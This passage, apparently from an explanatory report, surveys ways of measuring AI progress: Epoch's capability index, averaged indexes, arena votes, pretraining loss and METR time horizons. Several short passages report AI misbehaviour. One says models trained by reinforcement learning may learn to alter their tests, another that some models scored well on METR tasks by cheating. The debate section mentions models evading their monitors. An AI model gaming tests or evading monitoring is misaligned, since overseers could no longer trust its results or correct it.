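| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The intervals are small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and the 2026 models, so there is little doubt that the newer models are ahead. The last three models, however, score within 1.5 points of each other and their intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain.

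In November 2026 Epoch changed its statistical method. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the change was meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models. The new version calculates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the average of its range, and the interval covers the middle 90 percent. A model qualifies if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near either end carry little information.

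Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. On a benchmark where Astra would be expected to score 50 percent, Fable's 5-point lead would raise its expected score to about 60 percent if the benchmark's slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, or 74 percent if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's.

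Bogaart and colleagues can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. They put it at 72 percent for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 percent for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more informative than a leaderboard, where a probable lead and a near-certain one look alike. However, they are calculated on the assumption that the equation is right and the chosen benchmarks represent general capability, so they cover only part of the uncertainty.

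Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch fits all the models together and a new result for one can shift the others. Astra's score rose from 166 in an earlier analysis to 169, and Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166 by late October. The change of method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Anyone who quotes an index score should therefore give its date, and should give little weight to a difference of two or three points between scores from different months.

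### How well the index predicts other results

Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to test how well capability summarizes a model's results, by checking whether its results on some benchmarks help predict its results on others. They divided the scores into ten groups, fitted the equation to nine of them and predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each group. The predictions accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

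That is a good result for such a simple equation, although part of it comes from knowing which benchmarks are easy and which are hard. The fit was looser within individual benchmarks, where it explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on those with more than 25 scores, even though those scores had helped to set the scale. Predicting a missing score on a familiar test is also easier than predicting how a model will do at a new kind of work.

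A second check used results from outside the index. The evaluation group METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, and fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 percent of them. For the remaining models, the line accounted for 85 percent of the variation. When a single benchmark replaced the index, the figure was 75 percent for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a median of 62 percent across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The figure for FrontierMath was 97 percent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

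The index predicted time horizons better than most of the tests that went into it, which is evidence that pooling helps. But both capability and time horizons have risen steadily over the years, and two quantities that rise together will correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other. It would be stronger evidence if the index could predict which of two models released in the same month had the longer time horizon.

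Ho and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. They did this 100 times, each time randomly dropping some benchmarks, refitting the scale and calculating how fast the best models were improving. The median rate was 0.54 units per year, almost the same as the 0.55 they found with all the benchmarks, and 95 percent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

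Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that every formula for intelligence has an equally plausible rival with a very different result. In this experiment, the rival selections gave similar results. However, all of them came from the same 38 benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues think are probably biased toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. A collection built around social skills or manual work might still give a different result.

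The choice of benchmarks affects the weights in this index, even though nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would in effect count it twice. Ten coding tests and one vision test would produce an index mostly about coding. Users can select other benchmarks or give some of them extra weight, so two people can apply the method correctly and get different scales.

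### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and introduced its version in the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Two pages of online notes on those evaluations, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describe how it works. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. A model can get a score from whichever of the tests it has taken, which is useful because Anthropic keeps adding new ones.

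Few results connect Anthropic's private tests to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A score of 155 on one scale is not equivalent to 155 on the other.

Anthropic uses the index in its system cards, the documents it publishes about testing its models, to check whether its progress is speeding up. For Mythos Preview, it fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. With the breakpoint at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. The second estimate is much higher because it depends on one large jump over a couple of months.

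The next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it. This shows how much a conclusion about the speed of progress can depend on one model. It doesn't disprove the speedup, because Opus 4.7 was the less capable of the two.

A company can write private tests to match the risks it worries about, and outsiders can't publish the answers. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the difficulty of most of the index's benchmarks or test a competitor's model on them. The index is useful for comparing Anthropic's models with one another, but it could not become an accepted measure across the industry while most of its tests remain private.

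### Averaged indexes

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average the results of several. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this in its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests of economically useful tasks when Claude Fable 5 came out. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

An average is easy to understand, and anyone with the results can recalculate it. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. But every model has to be run on every test. Suppose model P scores 90 percent on an easy test and 10 percent on a hard one, for an average of 50. Model Q has been run only on the hard test and scored 20 percent. Q did better on the only test they share, and Epoch's method would put it ahead, but an average of the available results would put it far behind P.

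Averages also treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one, unless someone chooses other weights. Once the best models have saturated a test, it adds about the same amount to each of their scores and no longer separates them. The organizers then have to replace it, and the new averages can't be compared with the old ones. Epoch can add a harder benchmark and keep the earlier ones, because models tested on both show how the benchmarks relate.

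Either kind of index depends on decisions about how to run the tests. Claude Fable 5 had safety filters that sometimes blocked a request or passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis found this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index. An evaluator more interested in what the model can do could try to measure Fable alone, while one more interested in what a customer will get could count refusals and the older model's answers as part of the product.

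### Rankings from head-to-head votes

Another approach does without fixed questions. On the website LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes become ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If model A has rating *Rₐ* and model B has rating *R_b*, the expected share of votes for A is

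1/(1 + 10^(−(*Rₐ* − *R_b*)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes, and a lead of 400 points about 91 percent. If a model wins more often than its rating predicts, the rating goes up.

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's equation, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. The scale's zero point is again arbitrary. Ratings have no upper limit. A vote-based ranking also cannot run out of hard questions as a fixed test can, as long as visitors keep asking questions that reveal differences.

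That condition may fail as models improve. If two models answer an ordinary question correctly, the vote depends on tone, length or layout. A visitor who can't follow an advanced proof can't tell which of two proofs is right. The ratings therefore measure which answers people prefer, and developers can manipulate them. Preference may be what a company wants to know when choosing a chatbot for its customers, but it is a less reliable guide to ability in difficult subjects, where people may prefer the worse answer.

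Ho and colleagues add that votes are expensive to collect, while their method reuses existing results. It also rates the difficulty of the tests, which a ranking of models does not. Epoch leaves vote-based rankings such as WebDev Arena out of its index because its equation only works with scores between 0 and 1.

### What the index leaves out

Epoch compares its index to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. But an IQ score is a position among people, while an ECI score is a position relative to two AI models. The index has no built-in human ceiling, so it can keep rising after machines have surpassed everyone. It also has no marked human level, so it can support the claim that one model is more capable than another, but not that a model is smarter than people. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give people the same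 benchmarks and include their scores.

A single number also hides specialization. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Epoch's separate score for mathematics puts Astra at 170, meaning that it does as well on those tests as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a programmer who relied on the overall score might choose the wrong model. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. How well one number describes a model depends on how closely its abilities rise together.

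Ho and colleagues list several other limits. Their scores don't reflect speed or price, which affect how useful a model seems in practice. Many benchmarks are unrealistic, and some contain errors that make a perfect score impossible. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, which makes it hard to tell how far they are from succeeding.

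Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. To check, Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capability on benchmarks whose results major developers had published with their estimated capability on benchmarks whose results they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, slightly less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. This is weak evidence for or against tuning, because the difference is small enough to have arisen by chance and a developer could tune a model for both groups.

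A top score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate that work. In November Epoch again tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

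## Measuring how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error on text it has not seen. Measuring it requires no benchmarks, whereas an index like Epoch's needs people to choose a steady supply of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for all developers to share this measure.

Pachocki thinks that most AI techniques, though they appear to serve separate abilities, are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, researchers can track progress close to its source by measuring prediction error, without listing the abilities that make up intelligence or deciding how much each one counts.

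### Loss and perplexity

The unit that a language model predicts, a word or a piece of a word, is a token. To score the model, a tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that really came next and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and lower probabilities cost more. The average cost is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

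Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to the *i*th token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Two imaginary models start with the word "I" and predict the other three words one at a time.

| Word | Model A: probability | Cost (−ln *p*) | Bits | Model B: probability | Cost (−ln *p*) | Bits |
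|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| like | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.39 | 2 | | 0.92 | 1.33 |

Model A has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B has a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

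### Why prediction amounts to compression

Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent, and the columns of bits show why. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of model A. Before each word, the two copies produce the same probabilities, so both sides can build the same code, with short codes for likely words and long codes for unlikely ones. A word with a probability of 1/2 gets a code of one bit, a word with 1/4 gets two bits and a word with 1/8 gets three. The sender can transmit the three words in 6 bits, and the receiver can work out each word from its code. With model B, the same words take only 4 bits. In general a word costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. (This leaves out the size of the model, which both sides must already have.)

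Text can be compressed only if it has regularities, and a model has to learn them before it can use them. Knowing grammar saves bits on almost every word. Knowing chemistry saves some in a chemistry textbook, and a model that can do arithmetic needs fewer bits for the last line of a calculation. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also thought about pretraining this way and connected it with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that favors the shortest programs able to produce the data. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI uses the same weighting. Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable, but anyone with full access to a model can measure its loss.

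However, two models with almost the same average loss can differ a great deal in what they can do. Suppose one token on a page of 1,000 gives the answer to a hard problem. A model that can solve the problem might raise the probability of that token from 1 to 90 percent. This lowers the loss on that token by 4.5, but it lowers the average loss over the page by only 0.0045. Multiplying the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by 1.005 would lower the average slightly more.

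### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. It measured each as a base model, meaning after pretraining only. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two lowest levels below. The others come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The perplexities and bits follow from the definitions above.

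| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) also gives that value for a model that OpenAI did not name. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. That range includes a perplexity of 2, at which the model is about as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss. This level has no special mathematical significance, so the forecast is based on the pattern so far.

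That pattern is only clear in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can often forecast the loss of its next model, but a forecast of 0.70 doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

Mowshowitz also points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved enormously in that time, and he concludes that nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

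### Has progress in prediction sped up?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.07 takes more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one. Another drop of that size, from 0.76 to 0.69, would put a model in the middle of Pachocki's window.

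The factor of seven is uncertain. METR's estimates range from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The second line covers less than a year, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If one method splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 80, a model that needs 120 bits for the passage scores 1.2 bits per token with the first method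 and 1.5 with the second, though it predicts the passage equally well. The newer method has roughly twice as many tokens to choose from and usually splits a text into fewer of them, so the change may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the change came about two years too early to explain the break in 2026.

Another objection is that loss may not keep falling as fast, even if the numbers are right. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the company released a backlog of improvements, and its models' loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", without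 insisting that it is true.

Anthropic published its loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. That would fit with a backlog explaining much of the break in OpenAI's curve. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speedup at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration is probably real.

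Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's has bent upward along with OpenAI's loss curve. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that makes good use of thousands of tokens of reasoning can do better on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better reasoning at some times and mostly from better prediction at others, and an index that responds to both could rise steadily.

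That would also fit the earlier record. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The acceleration therefore appears in different years under the two kinds of measure, so a claim that AI progress has sped up is unclear unless the measure is specified.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, accepted much of Pachocki's case. He wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes him calling loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". Computation is an input that developers keep learning to use more efficiently. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with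 under 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect that kind of improvement in training methods.

Kaplan objects to using loss as the basis for a limit, mainly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
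|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki himself wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not reduce perplexity.

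GPT-4.5 is a harder case for Pachocki because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually means a model is fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't guarantee that it is weak. A safety limit needs that guarantee, because its purpose is to keep models below a certain level of capability.

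Part of o3's lead over GPT-4.5 may reflect what Anthropic's index contains. The index consists of benchmarks, which favor tasks that developers can grade automatically, and reinforcement learning improves performance most on those tasks. Epoch AI found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on this kind of setting. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more computation to produce each answer at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone.

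Pachocki could also answer that loss measures the pretrained model a developer starts with. GPT-4.5 lacked o3's training in reasoning, and adding it would presumably have produced a model better than either one. This is a reasonable defense of loss as a measure of the pretrained model, but it means that loss does not measure the finished system that people use.

### Gaming a limit

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily cheat. Companies normally want their test results to look good, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their results look bad. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan says a developer would lose almost nothing by evading a limit this way, since changes to the training can raise a model's loss without making the model weaker.

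For example, suppose the test code is indented with tabs and a developer trains its model only on code indented with spaces. The model gives every tab a low probability, so its loss goes up, though it is just as good at writing software. Developers could also cheat on a capabilities index by making a model fail tests it could pass, but Kaplan thinks they would lose more by doing so.

He also expects a limit on loss to push developers toward reinforcement learning. If only pretraining is limited, a company can keep improving its product by giving a smaller pretrained model more reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that this may be the more dangerous route. Reinforcement learning takes place in artificial environments, and a badly designed one can reward the wrong thing. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes all its tests may learn to alter the tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic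 has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

According to oaoage's Japanese article *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial and says there is no established science of alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The incentive still seems plausible, because the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows how much a company could gain with almost no change in its loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports a problem raised by Anthropic, that developers could spend the waiting period looking for better training methods and might then move ahead very quickly once the limit rose.

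### Why the companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. If one company's code is more repetitive, any model will predict it better, so two models with a loss of 0.8, one at each company, may not be equally strong. The companies may also split text into tokens differently. Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, for example whether each one has become steeper.

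An independent organization could fix part of this by giving every developer the same secret text and counting the bits per character, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. But the organization's choice of text can decide the ranking. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.8 on code and 2.2 on ordinary prose, and model B has 0.9 on code and 2.0 on prose. If half the text is code, B has the lower average loss, 1.45 against 1.50. If 80 percent is code, A has the lower average, 1.08 against 1.12. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same problem about weighting abilities, and here the choice of documents sets the weights. A model that did better on every kind of text would still rank first with any mixture.

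According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki had conceded in his own post that loss depends on idiosyncratic choices of data and tokens, that it may be too far removed from practical measures of ability, and that nobody knows how low it can go. No model will reach zero loss, because some text is unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer chooses for a file.

How much a gain matters depends on the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. On OpenAI's code, a model that cuts its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 23 percent of its avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.50, but 55 percent if it is 0.65.

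### Agreed limits on development

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to measure progress mainly to control its speed. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to pass each successive limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI systems behave.

Loss is a practical measure because a developer can check it during pretraining, before anyone has turned the model into an autonomous agent. It also keeps falling after the best systems have saturated most benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for creating limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

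Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. A single number for pretraining is not enough for that, so he proposes tracking three other things alongside loss:

- the general capability of the finished model, on a measure such as the Epoch index;
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

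The last two overlap with an earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. These measures address the danger more directly than loss does, because a model could be very good at predicting code and still do little of a company's research. They are also harder to standardize than an average error, because deciding what counts as a share of research takes judgment.

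Kaplan would combine the measurements with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of similar concerns about self-improvement.

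Either plan would depend on figures that only the companies can produce. Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's base models on its private code, and a company that wanted to stay under a limit would have a reason to overstate its model's loss. Kaplan therefore also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the measurements on models that the public cannot use.

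## Measuring the length of tasks a system can finish

An employer learns little from a pretraining loss of 0.76, and not much more from a score of 162 on Epoch's index. Some researchers prefer to set "intelligence" aside and measure the work a system can finish, in a unit that everyone understands. METR's time horizon uses human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use a 50 percent success rate for their main figure. A model's horizon is therefore the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes human experts.

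METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a model's time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. A task also counts as long only if the work can't be split up. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share it. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

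### Tasks and human times

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data to a new format, and write a program to do it (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that trains a language model run faster |

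METR wrote the very short SWAA tasks so that it could also measure early models such as GPT-2, which could complete almost none of the tasks in the other two collections. A program scores the answers to all the tasks.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks. For the other tasks, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On HCAST, these professionals earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people.

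A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable times. On RE-Bench, everyone instead had eight hours to get the best score they could. A model succeeds on one of these tasks if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

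### From test runs to a time horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running commands and editing files. METR counted every run as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

- *t* is the length of the task in human time.
- *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
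- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's equation.

METR's method differs from Epoch's mainly in how it determines the difficulty of a task. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long the task takes people, so METR's result is in minutes or hours instead of points on an arbitrary scale.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23 percent. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, which gives σ(1.2), or about 77 percent. The model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that are ln(0.8/0.2)/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes long.

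The 80 percent horizon is therefore a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon in this example. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps for real models, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter. The shorter figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work, though even an 80 percent success rate would be poor for most employees. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

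*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation for why agents fail more often at longer tasks. An agent may have the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay.

| Length of task | Success with METR's curve (slope 0.6) | Success with a 60-minute half-life |
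|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 0.002% |

A constant half-life would make the 80 percent horizon about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a model can fail at some short tasks and still succeed at some very long ones.

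That variety also affects what "half the time" means. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original tests. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer with a particular two-hour job therefore can't assume that GPT-5 has about a 50% chance of finishing it.

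### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By 2025, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that a straight line fit well. The horizon doubled every 207 days (roughly seven months), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

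Kelly said in 2017 that nobody could point to a regular doubling in AI's power. The length of tasks that AI systems can finish has doubled regularly, but that doesn't necessarily mean their capability has doubled too.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could get a good score by cheating. This brought the total to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests.

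The revision made recent progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because older models got lower scores on the new tasks and newer models got higher ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The models had not changed, so their horizons depend on which tasks METR includes. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

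The table shows the January estimates for five models, followed by two later estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
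| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The wide intervals overstate the uncertainty about the trend. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time will hardly change. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the growth rate more than any single horizon.

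*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which supports METR's trend. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people.

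### The 16-hour ceiling

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported the model's horizon only as "at least" 16 hours. It warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve past the data to estimate its horizon. Suppose a model completes 75 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is about 28 hours if the curve's slope is 0.6, but about 54 hours if the slope is 0.4. With so few longer tasks, it is hard to tell which slope is right.

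METR also knew least about the long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had completion times measured from people, and METR had estimated the rest. For these reasons, Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had called the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated" only weeks after its release.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting newsletter, put Mythos Preview at 87 hours by extrapolating from Opus 4.6. That estimate is well above the top of METR's interval, and the Opus 4.6 figure it starts from could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

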